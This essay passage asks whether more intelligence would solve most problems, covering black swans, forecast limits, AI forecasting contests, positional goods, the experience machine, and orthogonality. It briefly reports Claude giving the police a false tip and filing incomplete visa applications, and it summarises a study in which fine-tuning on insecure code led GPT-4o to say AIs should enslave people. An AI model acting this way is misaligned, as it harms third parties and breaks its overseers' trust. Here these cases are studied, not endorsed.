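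The ecologist Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, had already argued that researchers wrongly treat superintelligence as a technical challenge. Most of them ask how to make a machine pursue its programmer's goals, and pay little attention to the economy that shapes those goals. He imagines that engineers have solved the technical problem, that superintelligent machines faithfully serve companies, and that governments hardly interfere with markets. Competition then favours the companies that keep the most money to reinvest. For the economy as a whole, this amount is

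RE = F − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

where F is the value of output, w·L is the wage bill, i·K is what companies pay to the households that own capital, δ·K is the cost of wear on machines and buildings, and g is net taxes. Companies grow faster if they can reduce what they subtract. They might use AI to manipulate people into working for very little, or do without them. They might also stop paying their owners, because a company that paid out profits would grow more slowly than one that reinvested them all. In this scenario even the rich could lose, although every machine had done exactly what its makers intended.

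Pueyo gets this result by assuming that almost nothing restrains the market, so it is a warning about one kind of politics, not a forecast. Shareholders would presumably notice their shrinking dividends, and their own AIs could advise them to object. But any company that gave in to them would fall behind its competitors, so the shareholders would need rules that bound all companies. Pueyo finds some hope in this result because, if the rich are in danger too, they have a reason to support the redistribution and the smaller, less competitive economy that he favours.

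## Black swans and the limits of prediction

A country that had settled all its political quarrels could still suffer a disaster nobody expected. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, calls such an event a black swan, after the birds Europeans thought impossible until they found them in Australia. *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his 2007 book, gives a black swan three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, its effects are extreme, and afterwards people invent explanations that make it look predictable. He also counts good surprises as black swans, such as the spread of the internet.

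Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the hijackers. This seems to fit premise 1, since a black swan is by definition something its victims didn't know about. Taleb writes, "What you know cannot really hurt you." If people had expected the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, he says, fewer would have lived on the threatened coasts, and a warning system would have been in place.

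The claim that every problem is a problem of information goes too far. In July 2004, American emergency planners held an exercise about an imaginary hurricane that flooded New Orleans. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city and killed more than a thousand people. Officials had foreseen the danger but hadn't built strong enough flood walls or arranged enough buses. Still, many disasters do more harm because they come as a surprise, and a singularitarian can hope that greater intelligence would make surprises rarer.

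### Four reasons why nobody foresees an event

Sometimes the facts are already on file, but nobody has put them together. In July 2001, two months before the September 11 attacks, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that followers of Osama bin Laden might be training at American flight schools. In August, agents in Minnesota arrested a student pilot whose behaviour had worried his instructors. The CIA knew that two men it linked to al-Qaeda had entered the country. A machine that read every file might have connected these reports, though it would also have read thousands of false warnings.

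In other cases nobody has gathered the facts. The 2004 tsunami in Thailand had no precedent in recent centuries. In 2008 geologists digging on a Thai island reported a layer of sand left by a tsunami of similar size some 550 to 700 years ago. A clever adviser might have told them where to dig, but someone would still have had to dig to find the sand.

Chaotic systems such as the weather are hard to predict even with good data, because tiny measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless.

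Finally, an event may depend on a choice or an invention that nobody has made yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict tomorrow's discoveries in full, because anyone who could would already have made them. An opponent's choices are especially hard to predict when the opponent wants to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can strike either of two bridges and the guards can protect only one. If the attacker tosses a coin to choose, the guards will be at the right bridge half the time, however intelligent they are. To do better, they would need to see the coin or have enough guards for both bridges.

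Thinking alone helps only when the facts are already available. Otherwise an intelligent agent has to dig, measure, spy or build, and its success depends on premise 4.

### What better measurements buy in a chaotic system

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If the error is e at the start, and the forecast stops being useful when the error reaches E, then the forecast lasts

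T = 2 · log₂(E/e) days

Making the measurements ten times more exact adds the same number of days whether they were crude or excellent before.

| Improvement in measurements | Extra days of forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 |
| 1,000 times | 20 |
| 1,000,000 times | 40 |

To forecast a whole year further ahead, meteorologists would need measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more exact.

Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes that all errors grow at the same rate. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones. In his model, the limit of prediction was about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

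A simple sum shows why this limits how far ahead the weather can be forecast. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from features half the size of the largest weather patterns to the largest patterns. Suppose also that each time the features halve in size, the step takes 63 per cent as long, a ratio that comes from the standard theory of turbulence. The steps then last 5 days, 3.1 days, 2 days, 1.3 days and so on, and their total can never exceed 13.5 days. Observing features down to a thousandth of the size of the largest gives a forecast of 13.4 days, and observing them down to a millionth adds only about three hours.

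AI has still improved weather forecasts. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast, which was trained on decades of past weather data, beat the leading conventional model on about 90 per cent of the measures tested, in forecasts up to ten days ahead. In 2025 the atmospheric scientists Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast's forecasts for past dates, and some of the resulting forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. But they based the adjustments on the weather that followed, which a real forecaster cannot know, and small errors may grow more slowly in GraphCast than in the real atmosphere. The limit on useful forecasts may therefore be longer than two weeks, but nobody has shown that there is no limit.

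Amodei lists chaos among the limits that intelligence can do little about. But people often don't need a detailed forecast. Anyone can predict that July in London will be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next July.

An intelligent agent might also control what it can't predict. John von Neumann hoped that meteorologists would one day steer the weather with nudges in the right places, since a chaotic system magnifies nudges as well as errors. They would have to keep steering indefinitely, because nobody could calculate the effect of a nudge beyond the range of the forecast. Farmers and holidaymakers might also want different weather.

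### Rare extremes and short records

Extreme events are also hard to predict because they leave so few records. Suppose a town's 30 years of records include no severe flood. If such floods come once a century on average, the chance of such a record is 74 per cent. If they come once every 11 years, the chance is still about 6 per cent. The town's engineers can't tell from the record alone whether to expect a flood in the next decade or the next millennium.

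The uncertainty is much greater when extremes can be hundreds of times larger than ordinary events, as with losses from wars, earthquakes and financial crashes. In many such cases, the chance of a loss larger than x is roughly proportional to x^(−α), where α has to be estimated from records of past losses. Suppose an insurer has a loss of at least £1 million about once a year.

| Size of loss | Average wait if α is 2 | Average wait if α is 3 |
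|---|---|---|
| £1 million or more | 1 year | 1 year |
| £10 million or more | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| £100 million or more | 10,000 years | 1 million years |

Fifty years of records would contain about 50 losses of £1 million or more. If the best estimate of α from these is 2.5, the usual margin of error puts the true value between about 1.8 and 3.2, so the records fit both columns. A more intelligent statistician might find other evidence, as the geologists did in the Thai sand, but she couldn't get a precise answer from the insurer's 50 or so losses.

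People can also make their predictions worse by choosing the wrong formula. Taleb blames the bell curve, under which large deviations are almost impossible. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6 per cent. If daily changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, even a 10 per cent fall would happen only about once in 5 × 10²⁰ years. Thinking harder can correct this kind of mistake, and many statisticians had warned against it before the crash.

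The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Under risk, people know the odds, as in roulette, or can estimate them from many similar cases, as fire insurers do. Under uncertainty, the situation is too unusual for people to know or estimate the odds. Greater intelligence can turn some uncertainty into risk by finding similar cases that people had overlooked.

Many statisticians reply that one can give a probability to anything, since a person can always say which bets she would accept. But her probabilities cover only the possibilities she has thought of. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) points out that many important theorems about revising probabilities fail "when nothing like reality is in your hypothesis space." He was writing about forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but the description also fits what happens when a black swan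 arrives.

### How well AI forecasts

Some people can give useful probabilities even for events that will happen only once. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political and economic predictions for years and reported in 2005 that they were barely better than chance. Tetlock later found a small group of amateurs and professionals who did much better, and called them superforecasters. The benchmark ForecastBench now compares their accuracy with AI's.

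| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Someone who always says 50 per cent | 50 |
| Language models with no special tuning | Over 61 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Best specialised AI forecasters | 68.8 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| An infallible oracle | 100 |

Harford warns that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, has a suitably cautious title. The superforecasters and the AI systems are both much closer to guessing than to perfect foresight.

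The forecasting site Metaculus compares people and machines more directly, by having them answer the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by about 20 points a question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the lead had fallen to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and to 0.26 in the summer, when ten professionals faced the ten best bots. A lead that small could easily be luck. The four best individual forecasters were still human, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

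AI has also won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, shows a bot leading the summer contest on 20 August with 661 points, while a human was second with 621. By the end, AI systems held the first two places, as the news agency AFP reported, and no AI had won the Cup before. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. (Metaculus (2026) is running the autumn Cup until 1 January 2027, so it has no winner yet.)

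These results are good evidence for the middle version of the claim. Forecasting uses the same ability in many fields, and machines have gone from clearly worse than the best people to about equal to them in little more than a year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. A machine that forecasts as well would therefore give many more people good forecasts.

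### Questions that nobody asks

Somebody has to think of a question before a forecaster can answer it. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a contest that asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in three months and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by 15 March. The answers were uncertain but unlikely to astonish anyone. A contest held in August 2001 would probably not have asked whether hijackers would destroy the World Trade Center within a month, so its forecasters would have lost no points for failing to foresee the attack.

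Contest questions also have to be ones that will be settled soon. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this objection to the Metaculus results. The company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. An AI that predicts next month's share prices as well as a person does might still be much worse, or much better, than a person at predicting a war ten years away.

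Even when a contest asks about a rare disaster, the scoring hardly rewards accuracy. Suppose forecasters lose points equal to the square of their error, so that someone who always says 50 per cent loses 0.25 a question. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance and a forecaster says 1 in 100, she has overstated the danger tenfold. This adds only 0.00008 points to her average loss, so she could win the contest even if she misjudged the chance of every disaster in it this badly.

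Human crowds seem to have a related weakness. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but this average hid systematic bias in forecasts about some highly consequential areas.

A defender of greater intelligence can answer that machines could write the forecasting questions too. An AI could imagine a million disasters overnight and estimate the chance of each, which no committee could do. This might well catch dangers people have overlooked. But if it correctly gave 10,000 of them a 1 in 1,000 chance each, about ten would happen, and governments couldn't afford separate precautions against all 10,000.

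To choose precautions, a government also needs to know how much each one would help. This requires conditional forecasts, such as an estimate of how many people would die in an epidemic if the schools closed. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

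Conditional forecasts can also mislead. Voters might elect the opposition because the economy is bad, and it might stay bad under the new government, so a forecast that the economy will be bad if the opposition wins doesn't show that the opposition will harm it. The institute is testing whether AI can separate cause from coincidence in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real election.

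### Preparing without predicting

Taleb thinks people should make themselves robust to errors in their forecasts, so that black swans do less harm, rather than try to predict them better. A hospital with its own generator can keep working when a flood, a storm or a cyberattack cuts the power, even if its managers foresaw none of them. A bank with plenty of capital can survive losses from sources its managers didn't predict.

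This is a good reply to the claim that unpredictable events make intelligence useless. A superintelligence could look for weak points that many different disasters would expose, and design cheaper ways to protect them. But the generator and the capital cost money every year, and people have to agree to pay for them even though nobody needs them in most years.

Taleb imagines a legislator who makes every airline fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors just before 11 September 2001, so the attacks never happen. Airlines complain about the expense, voters see no benefit, and the legislator retires feeling like a failure. Information about what would have happened without the doors might have saved his reputation, but he couldn't have let the attacks go ahead to get it.

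*Question* (2014), a blog post by Andres Agostini on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, which promotes protection against threats to humanity, makes a much bolder claim for preparation. It lists people and organisations who supposedly "destroy, eternally beforehand, outrageous Black Swans." They include Stephen Hawking, the CIA, Royal Dutch Shell, American doomsday preppers and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which had paid for the New Orleans exercise before Katrina. Agostini credits their success to risk management and constant preparation, not to greater intelligence, and gives no evidence that these methods worked.

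### Whether the unknown favours intelligence

Yudkowsky argues that unknown possibilities are a reason to expect more from a superintelligence, although people usually treat them as a reason to expect less from a plan. Nobody in the nineteenth century foresaw molecular nanotechnology, and much of what people do today would have looked like magic in the eleventh century. There may be equally surprising techniques that nobody has thought of yet. Some will be useless or harmful, but an intelligent agent will look for the useful ones and avoid the rest.

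Suppose an agent can safely test ten undiscovered techniques, each equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less than the best existing method. It will find at least one improvement in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. Someone who had to adopt one of the techniques at random would gain nothing on average. Taleb similarly advises inventors and investors to try many things that cost little and might pay a great deal.

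Yudkowsky sees several problems with his own argument. New physics can bring bad news, as when physicists discovered that nothing can travel faster than light. If some undiscovered technique made faster travel possible, other civilisations should have found it and humans should have seen signs of them. He is also troubled that the argument seems impossible to defeat, since nobody can list the things that nobody has thought of. If there were no gains from undiscovered possibilities, he doesn't know how people could find that out, so he doesn't rest his case for an intelligence explosion on such gains.

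The argument is also much stronger for opportunities than for dangers, because a superintelligence can turn down a bad investment but can't choose whether an earthquake happens. Testing may be dangerous too, since if one of the ten techniques destroyed the laboratory, the agent might not get to use the other nine.

Yudkowsky concludes from the same argument that people can't reliably set limits on what an agent smarter than themselves could do, and that they will probably have only one chance to build one that cares about what they value. Taleb's remark about the hijackers applies here, because a machine's useful discovery or plan may be a black swan for everyone except the machine.

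Progress in AI is already unusually hard to foresee. Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem by the end of the year. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof that Alpöge found with Claude appeared in November. A single surprise would be weak evidence against the forecasters' methods, because events with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in 20, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the methods work badly for AI.

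AI systems also surprise the people who run them. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays reports that Anthropic's Claude gave the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing and submitted incomplete visa applications on a government website. Anthropic hadn't intended either, and it responded by disconnecting its internal tests from the live internet. These were small incidents, but more capable systems with more access could cause larger ones. Taleb thinks black swans have mattered more and more since the industrial revolution because the world has become more complicated, and rapid invention would complicate it further.

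Greater intelligence could foresee a larger share of surprises and still leave people with more of them. Suppose a machine foresees 80 per cent of the events that would now come as a surprise, but new inventions make such events ten times as common. People would then face twice as many surprises as before. The machine would have to foresee 90 per cent of these events to keep the number of surprises the same.

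## Human needs and questions of value

The full-information test gives a different result for each of the following needs. A hungry person needs food, someone with an incurable disease needs a cure that nobody has found yet, a lonely person needs other people's attention, and an ambitious person may need to beat everybody else.

| Need | What meets it | What trouble would be left if everyone knew everything relevant |
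|---|---|---|
| Food and shelter | Matter and energy | Somebody would still have to produce and deliver them |
| A cure | Knowledge | Somebody would still have to make the drug and pay for it |
| Love and recognition | Other people's attention or regard | Some people would not want to give it |
| Being first | Rank | Everyone except the winner would go without |

Cures are the best case for premise 1, because the missing knowledge is often the hardest part to get. Love supports the premise only in part. Two people who would like each other may live in the same city and never meet, and a well-informed matchmaker could introduce them. But a man who loves a woman who doesn't love him will be unhappy even if they know everything about each other.

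Attention also takes time. A singer with a million admirers and 16 waking hours a day could give each of them less than a tenth of a second. Machines have no such limit, and Kurzweil promises a choice of "millions of artificial people" in the virtual reality of 2029. These artificial people would help someone who wants company, but perhaps not someone who wants to matter to a particular person.

### How matter could become an information product

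Kurzweil's forecast that the value of almost every product will lie in its information rests on an argument with five steps.

1. A machine called a molecular assembler could build objects by putting molecular fragments exactly where a design requires.
2. With the right designs, one tabletop assembler could make almost anything, from computers and clothes to cooked meals.
3. It could also make more assemblers, so these would be cheap too.
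4. A product would then cost little more than its raw materials and its design.
5. Since the raw materials are cheap, the design would account for nearly all of the product's value.

He expects software to produce most of the designs, much as it now works out a chip's detailed layout from an engineer's description. Greater intelligence would then be a way to feed and house people.

The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley disputed the first step. He argued that a molecular robot would need several fingers to control a reaction, but that the fingers wouldn't fit and atoms would stick to them. Kurzweil replies that the actual designs use a single arm with a chemically active tip, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins from instructions. Smalley accepted that cells do this, but thought that their machinery needs water and can make little beyond the "meat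 and bone of biology". Cells are therefore good evidence that molecular machines can build things as complicated as a whale, but weak evidence that they could build a laptop. Kurzweil himself says that proteins severely limit the strength and speed of what biology can make.

Smalley also objected that one robot would need millions of years to make a tiny amount of anything. Kurzweil answers that assemblers would use trillions of robots, which would first make copies of themselves. Going from one robot to 10¹⁸, the highest number he mentions, takes about 60 doublings, or two months if each robot needed a day to copy itself. But the copying can't start until someone builds the first robot. Kurzweil expected full-scale molecular manufacturing in the 2020s, and by late 2026 nobody had built a general-purpose assembler.

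The effect on prices would vary by product. Eric Drexler, whose designs Kurzweil relies on, estimated that molecular manufacturing would cost 10 to 50 cents a kilogram, whatever the product. That would be very cheap for a computer, but ready-mixed concrete already costs only about ten cents a kilogram. At Drexler's prices, a 100-tonne house would cost $10,000 to $50,000, though an assembler might build a lighter one from stronger materials.

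The house would also need land. The economists Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger found that rising land prices explained about 80 per cent of the increase in house prices in 14 rich countries after the Second World War. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* describes an imaginary two-person nanotechnology company that has to pay for space and insurance. It predicts that the space would be cheap because the factory could be somewhere remote. Most families can't move as easily as a factory. Kurzweil thinks virtual reality will make cities obsolete, which would help people who live in a city only for their work.

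Energy is a looser limit. Kurzweil expected the world to need about 30 trillion watts by 2030, or 0.03 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the earth. Solar panels supplying that much would cover about 830,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Turkey, if they received an average of 180 watts per square metre and turned 20 per cent of it into electricity. But all the energy people use eventually becomes heat, even if better designs get more out of each watt. Kurzweil cites an estimate by the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas that people could use about 10¹⁵ watts without upsetting the planet's energy balance. That is about 70 times what the world used in 2005, and if use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would reach that level about 145 years later.

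### Why there can never be enough of some goods

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch asked why economic growth kept disappointing people who had wanted it so much. Part of his answer was that they wanted positional goods, a term he never clearly defined. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs Hirsch's meaning as scarce goods whose supply cannot grow much, if at all, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term.

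The limit may be physical, as with Rembrandt's paintings, since he is dead and can't paint more. It may also be social. A status symbol loses its point once everyone has one, and a beach is no longer undiscovered once tourists arrive, even if the sand and sea are as beautiful as before.

Suppose 1,000 families want the 100 houses with a sea view, and a superintelligence makes every family ten times as rich. They can all bid ten times as much, but 900 of them will still have no view. Top jobs are similar. If 100 people apply for ten such jobs and employers prefer the most educated, each applicant has a reason to study for two more years. If they all do, the same ten people get the jobs, after a combined 200 extra years of study. An AI tutor that doubled everyone's ability would also leave 90 people without one of these jobs, though the winners might do their jobs better and the others might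 use what they had learned elsewhere.

Hirsch described competition for positional goods as a zero-sum game, in which one person can gain only what another loses. Tyssedal says this is only roughly true, because the supply often isn't completely fixed. Builders can add a few houses to a suburb without spoiling it, and a new road can relieve congestion. Greater intelligence might lead to many more improvements like these. Hirsch also thought the competition wasteful, but in *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality*, the economist Nye says it helps spread the benefits of growth.

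Even information can be a positional good. A tip about a company's shares is worth most while few people know it. In a reflection included in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, Fred Hirsch's son Donald recalls that when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) decided to put its course materials online for free, it stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education. Kurzweil cites the same project as a sign that good teaching will soon be available everywhere. They can both be right, because anyone can now learn from the lectures, but employers couldn't use an MIT degree to choose between applicants if everyone had one. Donald Hirsch adds that education isn't purely positional, since a better-educated workforce can make everyone more prosperous.

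People could also compete at more things. If there were 1,000 games, each of 1,000 people could be the best at one, although they might all care most about the same game. Or each person could live in a virtual world and seem to win everything.

### Whether experiences alone would be enough

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes a later version in which people enter the machine for life and forget having done so. Everyone inside could experience owning a Rembrandt, having a sea view and a devoted lover, and being president. If the right experiences are all that people need, information would meet every need in the table at the start of this section, except that somebody would have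 to keep their bodies alive and the electricity on.

Nozick thought most people would refuse to enter the experience machine because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. The machine is also an awkward example for premise 1, which treats problems as a lack of information, because it works by taking information away. A champion who learned that her opponents were programs designed to lose might feel cheated.

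Most people do refuse, but their reasons are less clear. The philosopher Dan Weijers found that 84 per cent preferred reality, but that about a third of them had ignored a condition of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, suggests that people may refuse because they dislike risk and prefer whatever situation they are already in. He had earlier tested this by telling people that they were already in a machine and could leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that their answers depended heavily on what awaited them outside.

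Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that the reversed story has the opposite bias, because staying put now means staying in the machine. Anyone who left would also lose everyone they knew there. Weijers tried to avoid both biases with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality and must choose one for good. In Weijers's version, the machine would be much more enjoyable. Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

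| Choice | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine or stay in reality | 84% |
| Leave the machine for an unknown real life | 54% |
| Leave it for a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Leave it for life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| What Boris should do if the machine is far more enjoyable | About 45% |
| What Boris should do if he would be equally happy either way | 90% |

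Rowland thinks many people value contact with reality for its own sake but value pleasure more. This would explain why they would rather stay in the machine than go to prison, yet choose reality for Boris when he would lose no happiness. The two Boris studies had only about 80 participants each, but the difference between their results is large. Virtual worlds might therefore satisfy many people whose real lives are miserable. They would do less for a father who wants his daughter to be well, because the impression that she is well would not fulfill his wish.

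These surveys can't settle what people ought to want. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't is mistaken.

### From facts to goals

David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality moved from saying what *is* to saying what *ought* to be without explaining how they got there. Suppose a surgeon knows that an operation will give a patient two more years of life but leave him unable to speak. She can't deduce from this whether he ought to have it. She can ask what he wants, but to act on his answer she also needs a principle, such as that patients should decide for themselves.

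Some philosophers think that facts alone can establish what someone ought to do. John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars", he has made a promise, which puts him under an obligation, so he ought to pay. Critics answered that this argument works only for people who already accept that one ought to keep promises.

There may be moral truths despite Hume's gap, and if a great enough intelligence could discover them, a defender of premise 1 can count them as missing information. But an agent might know what is right and not care. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (2012) holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a chess program searches for moves that lead to high scores, and if a programmer reverses the scoring, it will search just as effectively for ways to lose.

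The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. It is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. If it is true, intelligence alone can't determine what counts as a solution. An agent that wanted only to reduce the number of sick people could achieve its goal by curing them or by killing them.

People also find it hard to say exactly what they want. Heylighen imagines a shopper who lists 24 things that matter in a product, such as price, safety and elegance. The shopper would still have to decide how much elegance to give up for more safety. King Midas, in the Greek legend, asked that everything he touched turn to gold and forgot that he would need to eat. A more intelligent adviser could have guessed what he left out, so intelligence can help people get what they meant to ask for, provided the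 adviser wants to help.

In blog posts in 2008, Yudkowsky recalled having believed as a young man that any superintelligence would understand what was right better than people do and would automatically do it. He had also argued that one could ignore the possibility that life has no meaning, since in that case no choice would be better than another. These views made hurrying towards superintelligence look safe to him, until he began to doubt that intelligence would bring good goals with it. His view of morality changed more gradually. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky 2002), he still allowed that morality might be objective, and said that his ideas about a good future would then probably be irrelevant.

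### Whether better understanding improves values

Many people think that knowledge improves values. Defenders of slavery made false claims about enslaved people, and correcting such claims removes an excuse. Amodei goes further in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He says that almost everyone agrees children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, and that it is a short step from there to saying the same of everyone's children. He thinks simple intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy tend to lead in this way to democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could make the logic clearer.

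The argument is plausible to people who share its intuitions. But it starts from values, so it doesn't solve Hume's problem of deriving values from facts, and a mind that didn't care about children could follow every step without being moved. Amodei also admits that not everyone will agree with the values in his essay.

Heylighen argues that intelligence and values can't be separated in the way the orthogonality thesis suggests, at least in language models. These models learn from human writing, which contains people's values as well as their knowledge. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will produce something like "morally wrong", because that is how people usually continue it. He says that a model asked for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible would never suggest using human flesh. He thinks these learned values also help models avoid the frame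 problem.

Heylighen has a good explanation of why language models often behave decently without anyone having written down a complete list of human values. But "never" is too strong, since human writing also contains murderers, swindlers and tyrants for a model to imitate. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards it sometimes said that AIs should enslave people, in conversations unrelated to code. This supports Heylighen's view that a model's skills and values are connected, because training it to write insecure code also changed the moral views it expressed. It also counts against his reassurance, because the model could still converse and write programs after its values had got worse.

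### What people would do afterwards

Some writers have tried to describe a good life in a world where machines have solved most problems. In a 2002 essay, which he later replaced with a longer series, Yudkowsky asks whether people who lived for a million years would run out of fun. He rejects stimulating the brain's pleasure centre directly and looks for fun in solving new, complicated problems. A more intelligent mind would tire of each kind of problem sooner, and might see a four-dimensional Rubik's cube as the same puzzle as the ordinary one. But people quickly tire of puzzles that could occupy an ape for years, and they have found far more interesting ones. The number of possible problems doubles with every bit added to the length of their descriptions, so he expects the supply of problems to grow faster than the boredom. He has no proof of this, and most long descriptions picked at random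 would make very dull problems.

He also worries about kindness, because nobody could save a loved one's life in a perfectly safe world. He suggests shared games in which one player could help another to win something she badly wants, such as a kingdom. She would have to be unhappy if she failed, so he considers keeping a little "managed unhappiness". Such a kingdom is also a positional good, because only a few players can rule one.

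Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a "solved world" with fully developed technology and good government. Machines would do all the paid work and remove the practical reasons for much of what people do in their free time. A drug could keep people fit without exercise, and robots might bring up children better than parents do. Bostrom thinks people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities that are worthwhile in themselves. They could also set themselves artificial goals, as mountaineers do, and find purposes in their ties to other people. For example, if a bride wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a machine with a better voice can't do it for him.

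Amodei also thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. He points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He enjoys swimming, playing video games and trying to cycle up a mountain faster, and it doesn't matter to him that others are much better. But these are all pastimes, and a nurse whose patients no longer needed her might lose something that a cyclist wouldn't. Amodei finds it harder to say how people would earn a living once AI could do everything more cheaply, and thinks a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer. He is more hopeful about meaning, because people are bad at imagining ways of life very different from their own. He says hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be meaningless.

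## The claim as an ideology: historical and sociological criticism

Some critics ask why so many people in the technology industry believe that greater intelligence will solve most problems, and who benefits from that belief, leaving aside whether it is true.

### Choosing problems to fit the solution

Evgeny Morozov, who writes about technology and politics, used his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here* to attack what he called solutionism, the habit of recasting complicated social questions as neatly defined problems with technical answers. One of his examples is BinCam, a kitchen bin with a phone in its lid that photographed the rubbish each time the lid closed. Workers hired online judged how well the household recycled, and the results went on Facebook so that households could compete.

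Morozov worries that, even if such devices work, people who recycle for points may stop caring about the reasons for recycling. He also worries that designers pick problems their tools can handle. A town could also reduce waste by taxing packaging, but that would take a vote. He also thinks some apparent defects of politics are useful. For example, two parties may be able to govern together only because each can interpret a vague agreement in its own way.

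His criticism applies to Kurzweil's advice to state a problem exactly and expect the solution to follow. As with wicked problems, stating the problem exactly may settle the political question before anyone has discussed it.

The physicist Alvin Weinberg defended "technological fixes" in 1966, arguing that it is easier to build a safer car than to make everyone drive safely. He conceded that a fix may create new problems and leave the deeper one unsolved, but thought it could buy time for slower social changes. His argument is a good defence of the weak version of the claim, that intelligence helps with many problems. Car makers did make driving much safer, although governments had to force many of them to fit seat belts.

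### Technocrats and cyberneticians

The hope that experts could replace politics is much older than computers. In 1803 the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon proposed that a Council of Newton, made up of scientists and artists, replace the clergy as spiritual leaders. In the winter of 1932–33, Americans were briefly fascinated by Technocracy, a movement whose leader, Howard Scott, wanted engineers to run the economy and replace prices with measurements of energy. The historian William Akin concluded that the movement failed because it never worked out how the engineers would come to power.

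Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, provided a theory of information for such hopes. John von Neumann, who first applied the word "singularity" to human history, took part in its founding conferences after the Second World War. But Norbert Wiener, who named the field, was wary of using it to govern. In 1950 he discussed a French friar's suggestion that machines might one day run states, and warned that the real danger was people using such machines to control other people.

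Two governments considered putting these ideas into practice. In Chile, the British cybernetician Stafford Beer helped Salvador Allende's government connect state factories by telex. The historian Eden Medina writes that the network helped ministers keep goods moving during a strike by truck owners in October 1972. It couldn't resolve the conflict behind the strike, and the army overthrew Allende eleven months later. In the Soviet Union, Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to manage the economy. According to the historian Benjamin Peters, the project failed largely because ministries fought over who would control it.

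Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) traces a path from cybernetics to Silicon Valley. Many young Americans who moved to communes in the 1960s had given up on politics and hoped to change society with better tools and a new consciousness. Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*, which included books on cybernetics, offered them both. People from Brand's circle later helped shape *Wired*, among them Kevin Kelly, who coined the term "thinkism" to criticize the singularitarian claim.

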